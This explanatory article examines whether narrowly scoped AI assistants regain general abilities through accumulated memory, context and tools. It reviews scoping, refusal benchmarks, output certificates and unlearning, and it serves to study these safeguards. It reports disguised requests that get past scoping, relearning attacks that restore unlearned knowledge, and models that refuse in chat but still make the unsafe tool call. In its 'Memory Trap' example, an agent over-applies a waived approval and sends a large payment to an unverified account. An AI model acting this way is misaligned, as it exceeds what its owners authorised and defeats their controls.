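# Do narrowly scoped AI models regain general capabilities through accumulated context?

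## What it means for a narrow deployment to regain general ability

A narrow deployment is an AI system that an organisation uses for one defined task or domain, such as answering questions about a tax form or handling refunds for a shop. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing poems and debugging software. Developers narrow it with instructions or further training, or they build a smaller model that learns only the job. The system's scope is the set of requests and actions that its owner intends it to handle. Many of these systems now keep notes between sessions, search the web and operate other software. Narrowing that holds on the first day may not hold after months of such use.

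### Weights, context, memory and tools

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed after release. The context, which is everything the model reads when it answers, changes from one request to the next. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) distinguishes three places where a capability can be stored: the weights, an external memory, and the context window, which is the stretch of text a model can read at once. That window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any worked examples, and the record of earlier tool calls.

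A model can do a task from examples or explanations in its context alone, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model shown three refund letters in a shop's house style will usually write a passable fourth.

Persistent memory extends the context across time. It belongs mostly to agents, which are language models that take actions over several steps instead of only replying. The memory may hold raw transcripts, or notes that the agent writes for itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe an agent as a model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a memory $M$, a function $r$ that retrieves from the memory and a function $w$ that writes to it. After each turn the memory becomes

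$$M_{t+1} = w(M_t, m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the new entry. The weights $\theta$ carry no time index. Unless somebody retrains the model, only $M$ moves, and any change that comes from months of use has to come through it or through the tools.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine, an order database or a payment system. Their results are added to the context like any other text. Some tools also do things the model cannot do by itself, such as moving money.

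### Why narrow jobs run on general models

A model deployed for a specific purpose still needs general language understanding, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. Suppose a customer tells a refund assistant that the kettle her sister gave her leaks and that she has thrown away the box. The assistant has to recognise a claim about a faulty gift without packaging, which takes a broad grasp of language and some everyday knowledge. Yunis, Huo and colleagues call confining a model to the wanted requests "scoping", and they study it partly because shopping bots give coding advice.

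Cost and convenience also lead developers to prompt general-purpose models rather than retrain them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems, both conducted during 2025. It found that 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, and that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed-source models. The teams reported that prompting survives model upgrades better and needs less data than retraining, and that the running cost is small compared with the wages of the experts whose time it saves. The percentages are rough because the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 general-purpose products, 13 of them platforms for automating business tasks, likewise found that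 most depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A typical narrow deployment therefore starts with far more ability than its job requires.

### A refund assistant, built four ways

A shop that sells small appliances and vitamins might want an assistant that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and refunds up to €50 on its own. Staff would handle larger refunds. The shop would not want the assistant to write code or, especially, to give advice about medicines.

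The instructed version is the easiest to build. The shop takes a general model and writes a system prompt telling it to handle refunds and decline everything else. For the version trained to refuse, an engineer trains the same model further on examples in which it answers refund requests and declines others. This training changes some weights, but it is meant to change when the model answers, and it may leave the knowledge behind the answers intact.

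The unlearned version goes further, because unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or abilities, in this case anything about medicines. The knowledge may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there without showing. One way to find out is a relearning attack, which briefly retrains the model on related data to see how fast the ability returns. Finally, the distilled version is a small "student" model that an engineer trains to imitate a large "teacher" on refund conversations. A student trained from scratch has almost no pharmacology in its weights, but one that started as a small general model may have some.

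Suppose all four versions have a persistent memory and a search tool, and work for six months. The memory fills with corrections from staff, summaries of odd cases, leaflets that customers pasted in to prove a vitamin was mislabelled, and perhaps a spreadsheet formula that somebody needed to total a large return. The weights haven't changed. What could each version do now?

The assistant restricted only by instructions could write code all along, so the question is whether it still declines to. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt has less influence as the surrounding text grows. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) reports experiments in which the drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal lowered the level it reached. Both papers deal with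 long conversations, so their findings may not apply to six months of stored notes.

Accumulated notes might make a request look enough like refund work that the assistant trained to refuse no longer does so. The assistant that underwent unlearning might recover its pharmacology knowledge from its weights or get it from the leaflets. The distilled assistant has the least to recover and depends most on what it can learn by reading.

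### Four meanings of "regain"

Suppose the assistant fails a question about medicines on the first day and answers it correctly in the sixth month. The change could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

One possibility is that a suppressed ability has returned because something in the context triggered knowledge that the weights still largely contained. Wang and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, which they call backflow, in which knowledge left in the weights resurfaces during a conversation and the agent writes it into memory, undoing a deletion that had looked complete. To isolate this case, a tester would remove every passage related to medicines from the memory, disconnect the tools and ask again. A correct answer would then point to the weights as the source. As a control, the tester would give the same stripped memory to a comparable model that was never trained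 on medicines. If that model also answers correctly, the remaining notes were leaking the answer.

Or the model may have learned an absent ability from its context. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate the idea with animals. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, as though the model had never met one. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs the last two for zebras and other permitted subjects. A user who defines a tiger in those terms gets a model that can reason about tigers. The clean test uses something that cannot be in the weights. A tester adds a leaflet for an invented supplement with invented dosing rules, then asks about a case that the leaflet does not list. A correct answer has to come from the leaflet, and it should vanish when the leaflet does. (Asking about a case that the leaflet does list would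 be an open-book test, which shows that the model can find an answer in a passage and rather little about whether it has learned to work one out.)

A tool may also supply what the model lacks. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on facts about public figures that they wanted it to forget. It scored 57.7 before unlearning and 44.6 after. With search and other tools attached, the unlearned model scored 68.6. This is higher than the original model's score without tools, so recovered knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation; the tools brought in facts that even the original model could not produce alone. To test whether an ability depends on the tools, a tester can remove them and change nothing else. However, an agent that has saved a search result in its notes will still pass, so the tester then has to trace where the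 note came from.

In the last meaning, the agent gains no new ability but comes to treat more actions as permitted. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user, during a routine file clean-up, tells an agent to go ahead without checking. The agent records the rule "do not ask for confirmation" but not the occasion for it, and in a later session it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. In the shop, a manager might waive approvals for one afternoon during a kettle recall, and months later the assistant might refund €900 to a stranger without asking anyone. A sandbox test on the first day would show that the assistant already had this ability. If a member of staff explicitly authorised a €900 refund, the assistant would issue it, because the call to the payment system is the same as for €40.

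The authorisation test also helps classify the instructed assistant, which will code on the first day if told that coding is allowed. If it later drifts into coding uninvited, it has widened what it treats as permitted, not regained an ability. The version trained to refuse is harder to classify, because permission may unlock some requests and leave others refused. Only the requests it still refuses count as suppressed in the sense used here. "Scope creep" covers all of these cases, since it means any gradual widening of what a deployment does or can do beyond its intended scope.

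### The erosion argument

The case for expecting narrow deployments to widen with use rests on four premises.

1. The restriction leaves the model able to learn from context.
2. Ordinary use brings the missing information, examples or permissions into the context.
3. The model applies them outside its task.
4. Nothing outside the model stops it.

If all four hold for some ability, the deployment gains that ability as its history grows, although nobody has touched the weights.

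The first premise is about what the restriction spares. Builders have a reason to spare in-context learning, since a refund assistant without it could not follow a returns policy that the shop changed this morning. Shumailov and colleagues build their argument on the same point. Let $M$ now stand for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ for the material that the developer wanted gone. Their claim is that a suitable prompt can make the two behave alike on that material:

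$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

They argue that this holds even for perfect unlearning, because a model that never saw the forbidden material can still read a description of it.

The important word in the second premise is "ordinary". Shumailov and colleagues consider an adversary who composes the prompt on purpose. The erosion argument holds only if the material arrives without an adversary, through leaflets, corrections from staff and one-off favours, and then stays, which depends on what the agent writes down. Owners do have a motive to let memory build up. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a simulated bank's customer-service agent a memory and let it attempt 97 tasks four times each, without changing the model's weights. Notes based only on whether an attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and notes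 based on corrections raised it to 2.6 times. All three work for the company that makes the memory system. Every task was within the agent's job, so the study bears on the motive for keeping a memory but didn't test whether memory widens the agent's scope.

The third premise is that stored context transfers to unrelated requests. A note saying that recalled kettles need no approval does no harm while the assistant applies it to recalled kettles. Erosion follows only if the memory returns the note for an unrelated request and the model acts on it there. Similarly, for knowledge to transfer, the memory has to return a leaflet stored as proof of mislabelling when another customer asks how many tablets are safe.

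The fourth premise concerns the systems around the model. If the payment system itself rejects refunds above €50, an assistant that acts as if it could approve larger ones produces a failed transaction and a log entry. Similarly, a filter on outgoing replies might catch dosing advice.

The premises apply to one ability at a time. They could all hold for dosage facts but fail for programming, or hold for the unlearned assistant but fail for the distilled one. Several separate gains also don't amount to general ability. An assistant that has picked up information about vitamins and kettle recalls, plus one spreadsheet formula, has a wider scope than its owner planned but is still far less general than the model it came from.

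### What a direct test would look like

The most informative experiment would take one restricted model, keep its weights fixed, and give it a long run of ordinary work within its scope. At intervals the experimenters would copy the memory and put the same set of out-of-scope tasks to the copy, writing nothing back, so that the test does not contaminate the history. The tasks should span many subjects, to tell a few recovered topics from a general recovery. Let $S(R, M_t)$ be the restricted model's score on them with the memory it has after $t$ interactions, and $S(G, M_0)$ the score of the unrestricted general model with an empty memory. The share of lost ability that has come back is then

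$$\rho(t) = \frac{S(R, M_t) - S(R, M_0)}{S(G, M_0) - S(R, M_0)}.$$

A value that stays near 0 as $t$ grows would count against erosion, and a value climbing towards 1 would confirm it in its strongest form. Running the test with and without tools, and with the relevant passages deleted from memory, would show which kind of regaining occurred. Changes in permission need a separate measure, such as how often the agent takes an action that requires approval without asking first.

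As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which made two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about fictitious authors and then gave them a persistent memory. On questions about the forgotten authors, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 19.9 to 26.5, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 39.5 to 40.9. However, the memory was fixed, so the experiment compares models with and without memory but doesn't test the effect of a growing history. The reason for the rise is also uncertain. According to the paper's diagram of the set-up, the memory held no record of the forgotten authors. The score counts words shared with the reference answer, so notes about other authors may have taught the model how such answers are usually worded.

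Other experiments let history accumulate but did not restrict the models first. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same requests at successive stages of memory. That schedule would suit a test of regained ability, but they counted safety violations such as leaked records and did not measure out-of-scope ability. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) had agents with fixed weights keep notes while working through 200 instances of 25 kinds of visual puzzle, then tested them on 100 puzzles of unfamiliar kinds. The notes did not reduce the feedback that GLM-5.3 Flash, the stronger of the two main models, needed on the new puzzles. With expert guidance on how to keep notes, the reduction was 7%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Because these models had not been restricted beforehand, the result bears on whether notes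 build new general skill but leaves open whether they can restore an old one.

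## How prompts, training and certificates keep a model on topic

Yunis and colleagues write scoping as an optimisation problem, in which the model should accept the requests that belong to its job and refuse the others. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and let $g$ be a test that returns 1 when a reply is a refusal and 0 when it is an answer. The developer wants a change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes

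$$\mathbb{E}_{x_a}\, g\big(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_a)\big)\ \text{small} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\, g\big(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_r)\big)\ \text{large},$$

where $x_a$ ranges over requests within the job and $x_r$ over requests outside it. The first quantity is the share of proper requests that the model turns away, and the second is the share of improper ones. The answers to proper requests should also stay as good as they were.

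Unlike unlearning, scoping in this sense concerns only the model's replies. A refund assistant that declines every question about medicines meets the definition, even if its weights hold the contents of a pharmacology textbook. The value of scoping over a long deployment therefore depends on whether the model keeps refusing off-topic questions as its context fills up.

### From a system prompt to circuit breaking

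Yunis and colleagues first posted their comparison of scoping methods in 2024. They used models with seven or eight billion weights, which are now small and old, so the numbers are out of date, but developers still choose among much the same methods. The training data came from a public collection of language tasks, with up to 2,048 examples of requests to accept and as many of requests to refuse. They then tested each model on kinds of request that had appeared in neither group.

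The simplest method is a system prompt. The one in the study told the model to answer only requests related to its task, such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive or negative), and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. All the other methods kept this prompt and added something to it.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the refund assistant to refuse, with examples that gave the correct answer to each proper request and a stock refusal to any other. Preference training uses pairs of replies instead. The researchers marked the correct answer as the better reply to proper requests and the refusal as the better reply to improper ones, then trained the model to favour the better reply. In both cases they trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights frozen, so anyone who can delete the added weights gets the general model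 back.

A probe is a small, separate classifier that leaves the model unchanged. It takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Yunis and colleagues averaged the activations in each layer over all positions in the text and trained the probe to accept or reject requests based on these averages.

Circuit breaking also works on the internal activations, but it changes them. Write $r_\theta(x)$ for the activations at some chosen layers when the model reads $x$. The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

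$$\lVert r_\theta(x_a) - r_{\theta+\Delta}(x_a)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\{0,\ \cos(r_\theta(x_r),\, r_{\theta+\Delta}(x_r))\}.$$

The first term keeps the activations for proper requests where they were. The second pushes the activations for improper requests until they are at right angles to the old ones, so the later layers can make little use of them. The model then often repeats the same few tokens (words or pieces of words), which the researchers counted as a refusal. A shop would want to catch this output and replace it with a polite sentence.

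The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B, which the researchers scoped to two different jobs. For the text job, they trained it to accept six kinds of task, including summarising and dialogue, and to refuse maths word problems and questions about the output of small programs. For the maths job, they swapped the accepted and refused groups. Neither job's training included question answering or general requests, such as writing a recipe.

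| Method | Text job: unseen kinds refused | Text job: proper requests refused | Maths job: unseen kinds refused | Maths job: proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |
| Circuit breaking | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 54% | 7% | 64% | 26% |

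These are averages over few kinds of request, with spreads of up to 28 points, so only the large differences are informative. Every method except the bare prompt made the model refuse at least 95% of requests of the kinds covered in training. After fine-tuning for the text job, the model refused only 28% of requests of unseen kinds, fewer than with the prompt alone. It had apparently learned to refuse maths and programs and to answer most other things. In further experiments, fine-tuning did much better once the refusal examples covered more kinds of request, and circuit breaking had its advantage when they covered few.

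Over six months, a refund assistant will get requests that nobody at the shop anticipated, so the columns for unseen kinds of request are the most useful for planning. Circuit breaking looks good in those columns, but Yunis and colleagues found it hard to tune because the results changed a lot with small changes in the number of training steps. They recommend fine-tuning and probes unless diverse refusal examples are scarce.

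### How larger models did with a system prompt alone

Most owners prompt an off-the-shelf model, so results for larger models with a careful system prompt are closer to practice. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants and ran each on 20 open models and six closed ones. One assistant, BankHelper, answers questions about balances, card activation and general banking. Its prompt lists what it may and may not do, and includes a stock refusal and examples of good replies.

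Each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 off-topic questions from a public exam-style test whose subjects run from astronomy to law. Every off-topic question also came in a disguised version, which resembled the assistant's normal work but still asked for the same information. Let $A$ be the percentage of proper questions that the model accepts, and $R$ the average of its refusal rates on direct and disguised off-topic questions. The score is their harmonic mean,

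$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of $A$, the percentage of proper questions a model accepts, and $R$, the average of its refusal rates on direct and disguised off-topic questions. A model that answers everything has $A = 100$ and $R = 0$, so it scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 50. A model that refuses everything also scores 0. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of proper questions and refused 69.7% of direct off-topic questions and 4.2% of disguised ones, so its $R$ is about 37 and its score is 53.9.

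| Model (tested in 2025) | Proper questions accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version (open) | 82.1 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
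| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

On average, the twelve open models in the main comparison refused about 70% of direct questions and 26% of disguised ones. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scored higher than Mistral 24B, which Lei and colleagues name among the strongest open models. But reasoning did not help in general, and it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score from 71.6 to 34.2.

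Accumulated notes might disguise an off-topic request by accident, even though most of a shop's customers have no reason to disguise one deliberately, as an adversary would. A model that refuses only plainly off-topic requests would then have little protection against erosion.

The closed models date from around September 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published scores on this test for models released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests whether agents break a safety policy. It ran thirteen models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, as agents with tools and a written policy, in interactions lasting many turns. It tracks how unsafe failures accumulate from turn to turn and how often an agent fails after it has already refused. However, an agent could do well on *BLINDSPOT* and still answer off-topic requests, such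 as a request for a poem.

Refusals in conversation may be a poor guide to what an agent does with its tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused an unsafe request in text but made the corresponding tool call when they had the tool. In the worst case, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. These requests were unsafe, not merely off topic, but the refund assistant can also act as well as reply, and a good *OffTopicEval* score reflects only its replies.

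### Cheap improvements to a prompted model

A fuller system prompt helps a model refuse direct off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues added the eight paragraphs of the *OffTopicEval* prompts one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of direct off-topic questions with only the first paragraph and 71% with all eight, and it still accepted over 96% of on-topic questions. It refused no more than 5% of disguised off-topic questions at any prompt length.

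For those, a reminder placed after the user's message worked much better. It contained instructions to forget the text above, reread the system prompt and decide whether to respond. Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.9 to 95.0, and it refused 85% of disguised questions. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65.1 to 91.9. These models could evidently identify disguised questions as off topic, but answered them because the latest message influenced them more than the system prompt did. *Drift No More?* also found that simple reminders reduce drift. But this reminder also made the model begin its reply with a yes or a no, so part of the gain may come from forcing an explicit decision.

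The same reminder lowered Gemma-3 27B's score from 63.9 to 51.2. The model refused more off-topic questions but accepted only 37% of on-topic ones. A shop that added the reminder without testing it on real refund requests could find that its assistant turns away most of its customers.

Developers with access to a model's internals can instead use activation steering. Lei and colleagues asked a model the same questions under its normal system prompt and under an inverted one, which told it to accept what it should refuse and refuse what it should accept. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two sets of activations while the model ran. Scores rose by 3 to 17 points across six combinations of model and assistant. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports better results from a calibrated version in models that read images as well as text. Those models refused out-of-scope queries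 at a high rate and seldom refused in-scope ones.

Fine-tuning lowered the scores of both models that Lei and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants. Gemma-3 27B dropped from 63.8 to 58.2, and Qwen-3 4B from 50.9 to 8.9. This does not directly contradict Yunis and colleagues, who trained each model for one fixed scope. Lei and colleagues wanted a model that would respect whatever scope its prompt described, which is hard to learn from only ten scopes. Their training answers to in-scope questions also came from the models themselves, running without a system prompt, which may have taught the models to reply as if they had none.

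### What earlier turns do to refusals

All the results so far come from single requests. Two experiments in *OffTopicEval* add some history before the request, and they are among the few that offer direct evidence on whether scoping weakens with use.

The first used an assistant called HRHelper. The researchers opened with a disguised off-topic question that a model had already accepted. Right after the model answered, they asked more off-topic questions and measured how many it refused.

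| Model | Direct refused, no history | Direct refused, after one accepted | Disguised refused, no history | Disguised refused, after one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% | 99.1% | 74.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 29.2% |

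After one lapse, Llama-3.3 refused plainly off-topic questions half as often. Mistral and Gemma kept refusing those, but their refusal rates on disguised ones each fell by more than 50 points.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The disguised question stays in the context, so its wording may still affect the model in the second turn, separately from any effect of the model having answered it. The experiment had no control in which the model answered an undisguised off-topic question first, which would have separated the two effects. HRHelper is also unusual. Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions as HRHelper but only 4% on average across all 21 assistants, so the refusal rates of most others had much less room to fall.

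The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Here the assistant was BankHelper, and a number of proper banking questions came before the off-topic one. With direct off-topic questions, Qwen-3 kept refusing about 99% however many banking questions came first. Gemma and Mistral also began with high refusal rates and slipped a little, with 3 to 6% of outcomes flipping. Llama and Phi-4 began lower and declined further. With disguised questions the history did more harm. Gemma's rate of wrongly answering them rose sharply as the banking questions accumulated, and Llama's and Phi-4's rose moderately. Mistral answered most of them from the start, and Qwen-3 hardly changed. (The appendix that reports this labels the first set of results as disguised questions in its text and as direct ones in the figure's caption. The caption fits the high refusal rates better.)

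A run of legitimate work weakened refusals in most of these models, but those that started out refusing plainly off-topic requests well became only slightly worse at it. Accepting a single off-topic request weakened Llama-3.3's refusals far more. The comparison is loose because the assistants differ, but it suggests that the history's content matters more than its length. For the refund assistant, the spreadsheet formula it once wrote for a colleague would be more worrying than the thousand refunds around it. Neither experiment involved stored notes, which can bring such an item back months later.

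Yunis and colleagues ran a similar check on their trained models, placing one complete on-topic exchange before the off-topic request. Circuit breaking held up well, and a model scoped to working out the results of programs still refused nearly all requests of unseen kinds. The probe did worse than usual on unseen kinds when the job was sentiment analysis, probably because it averages activations over the whole text. If nine-tenths of the context is on-topic, the off-topic request contributes only a tenth of the average, and a long memory would shrink that share further. Running the probe on the newest message alone might avoid this, though the message can be hard to judge without the earlier context.

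They also found that circuit breaking changed the model's activations throughout the context, while fine-tuning and preference training changed them only near the end. This is consistent with circuit breaking's better results. Whether circuit breaking also stops a model from using information supplied in the context is a separate question.

### A bound that holds for every context

Test results cover only the contexts that somebody tried. Claude Opus and GPT-5 scored high, but Lei and colleagues still got agents built on them to answer a coding question by disguising it further. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes VALID, a method with a mathematical guarantee for all contexts, including those an attacker writes.

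The method needs two models. The first is a capable general model, $L$, which gives reply $y$ in context $x$ with probability $L(y|x)$. The second is a much smaller guide model, $G$, which the developer trains from scratch only on text from the domain. The guide assigns reply $y$ a probability $G(y)$ without seeing the context. The developer also picks a threshold $k$ and a maximum number of attempts $T$.

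1. $L$ reads the context $x$ and draws a reply $y$, which is $N$ tokens long.
2. The system computes $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}$, which measures how much more likely the reply is under the general model than under the guide.
3. If the result is at most $kN$, the user receives $y$. If it is larger, the system discards $y$ and goes back to the first step.
4. After $T$ discarded replies the system abstains.

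The threshold grows with $N$ because the general model usually assigns each token a somewhat higher probability than the guide does, so the gap widens with length even for good replies.

Call the whole system $M$. The guarantee is that for every context $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The proof has two cases. If a reply $y$ fails the test in context $x$, the system never outputs it, so $M(y|x) = 0$ and the bound holds. If $y$ passes, rearranging the test gives $L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Each attempt draws $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts, so the probability of ever outputting $y$ is at most $T \cdot L(y|x)$, which is no more than $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$. This last expression does not depend on the context, so six months of notes can change which replies the general model proposes but cannot raise the upper bound on any reply's probability.

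Suppose the shop trains a guide on refund conversations, and consider two ten-word replies, counting each word as one token. The first is "Your refund will reach your card within five working days." The second is "Take two tablets every six hours with plenty of water." The probabilities below are the constant per-token values that Emde and colleagues use to illustrate their method. The general model assigns 0.1 to every token in both replies. The guide assigns 0.05 to each token in the refund reply and 0.01 to each token in the dosage reply. Let $k = 2$ and $T = 1$.

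| | Refund sentence | Dosage sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $L(y\mid x)$ | $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$ | $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$ |
| $G(y)$ | $0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$ | $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$ |
| $\log_2$ of the ratio | $10 \times \log_2 2 = 10$ | $10 \times \log_2 10 \approx 33.2$ |
| Threshold $kN$ | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome | accepted | discarded |
| Bound for every context | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-14}$ |

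The bound on the refund sentence is a thousand times higher than the probability the general model assigns to it, so the bound doesn't restrict that sentence. But the bound on the dosage sentence is about ten thousand times lower than the general model's probability for it.

Suppose a customer pastes in a leaflet that contains the dosage sentence, and the general model's probability for each of its tokens rises to 0.9. The ratio per token is now 90 and the logarithm for the sentence is about 65, so the sentence is even further from passing. An attack that makes the general model more likely to produce a forbidden reply also makes the test harder to pass, so the sentence can pass only in contexts where the general model would almost never produce it.

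The same calculation can also block the shop's proper answers. If the notes about a case make the refund sentence more predictable, raising each token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio per token becomes 10 and the system discards the sentence, as it did the dosage sentence. A growing memory might then make the system refuse more proper work. Emde and colleagues did not test accumulated histories, so the size of this effect is unknown.

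They did measure how many good answers are lost on ordinary prompts. For medical questions, they paired Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million weights, trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They took the off-topic replies from a general reading-comprehension set. To get all of these replies under a bound of $10^{-5}$, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers. They also used a benchmark of medical questions, counting an item only if the model was right and the test let the correct answer through. The score fell from 73.4% with no certificate to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. A larger $T$ recovers some of the lost answers but loosens the bound in proportion.

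The guarantee covers one reply at a time, and this is its main weakness. A shop cares about the chance of any medical advice, and there are countless ways to word it. Adding up the bounds over all forbidden replies of length $N$ gives

$$\sum_{y} 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) = 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G_N,$$

where $G_N$ is the guide's total probability of producing some forbidden reply of that length. With the numbers above, $2^{kN}$ is about a million. The sum is below 1, and so tells the shop anything at all, only if the guide itself would produce a forbidden ten-token reply less than once in a million tries. For longer replies the multiplier soon becomes astronomical. Emde and colleagues accept that nobody can list the forbidden set or compute the sum, and they certify the worst single reply in a finite test set instead.

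The paper gives the example of a system that handles ten requests a second, whose owner can tolerate one forbidden response a year from a test set, and suggests a certificate with a bound of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests a second is roughly 315 million a year, so that bound is right for one particular response. For a test set of a thousand responses, the expected number of forbidden responses a year could be up to a thousand times higher.

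The guide checks replies without seeing the context, which makes the guarantee possible but also lets some bad replies through. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same reply would pass if the question were how often to shower, where it is terrible advice. At the shop, "Yes, that is fine" is a normal reply about a missing box and a dangerous one about combining two medicines. Training the general model to repeat the question in its answer would reduce the problem, because the reply would then have to mention the medicines.

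The bound also depends on the text used to train the guide. If the shop retrained the guide on six months of its own transcripts, including pasted leaflets, dosage sentences would become more probable under $G$ and their bounds would rise. The training data would then reintroduce the drift that the certificate prevents the context from causing.

Finally, a guide this small has a limited grasp of meaning. Emde and colleagues expect that it often could not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They say the method can silence a model but probably not align it. "Your refund of €900 is on its way" is ordinary refund language and would pass easily, so stopping the €900 payment requires a limit in the payment system.

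## Whether unlearning removes an ability or only suppresses it

Unlearning, unlike scoping, is meant to remove the knowledge itself. If it only suppresses that knowledge, the right notes might bring it back even if they contain none of it.

### What separates a suppressed ability from an absent one

A suppressed ability is still largely in the weights, and an absent one is not. Nobody can read facts directly off billions of numbers, so the distinction needs a test, and a practical one is how much training the model needs before it performs well. Let $n(\theta, s)$ be the number of training examples that a model with weights $\theta$ needs to reach a score of $s$. Let $\theta_u$ be the weights after unlearning, and $\theta_{\text{never}}$ the weights of a comparable model whose training data never included the material. The ability is suppressed if

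$$n(\theta_u, s) \ll n(\theta_{\text{never}}, s),$$

and absent if the two numbers are about equal. Many real cases lie somewhere in between.

A model's ordinary answers cannot show whether unlearning removed an ability or only suppressed it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to unlearn a series of paper abstracts and pieces of computer code. Two of their runs differed in how much each training step changed the model. The original model scored 78.9% on the forgotten text, and both unlearned versions scored about 0%. The researchers then briefly trained each version on that text again. One returned to 78.2%, and the other reached only 2.1%.

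A middling score is just as ambiguous. On questions with four options, a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. A model that still knows most of the answers but often ranks a wrong option first could get the same score.

### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods train the model on two sets of text at once, the text to forget, $x_f$, and a sample of text to keep, $x_k$. They minimise

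$$L_{\text{forget}}(x_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(x_k),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to each next token of a text. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the text to be forgotten, and in its simplest form does nothing else. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down indefinitely. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, note that long runs therefore badly damage the model's general usefulness. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to penalizing every word equally. Gradient ascent on "Take two tablets every six hours" would make the model worse at predicting "two" and "every", words that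 a refund assistant needs. Gradient difference limits the harm by adding ordinary training on the text to keep.

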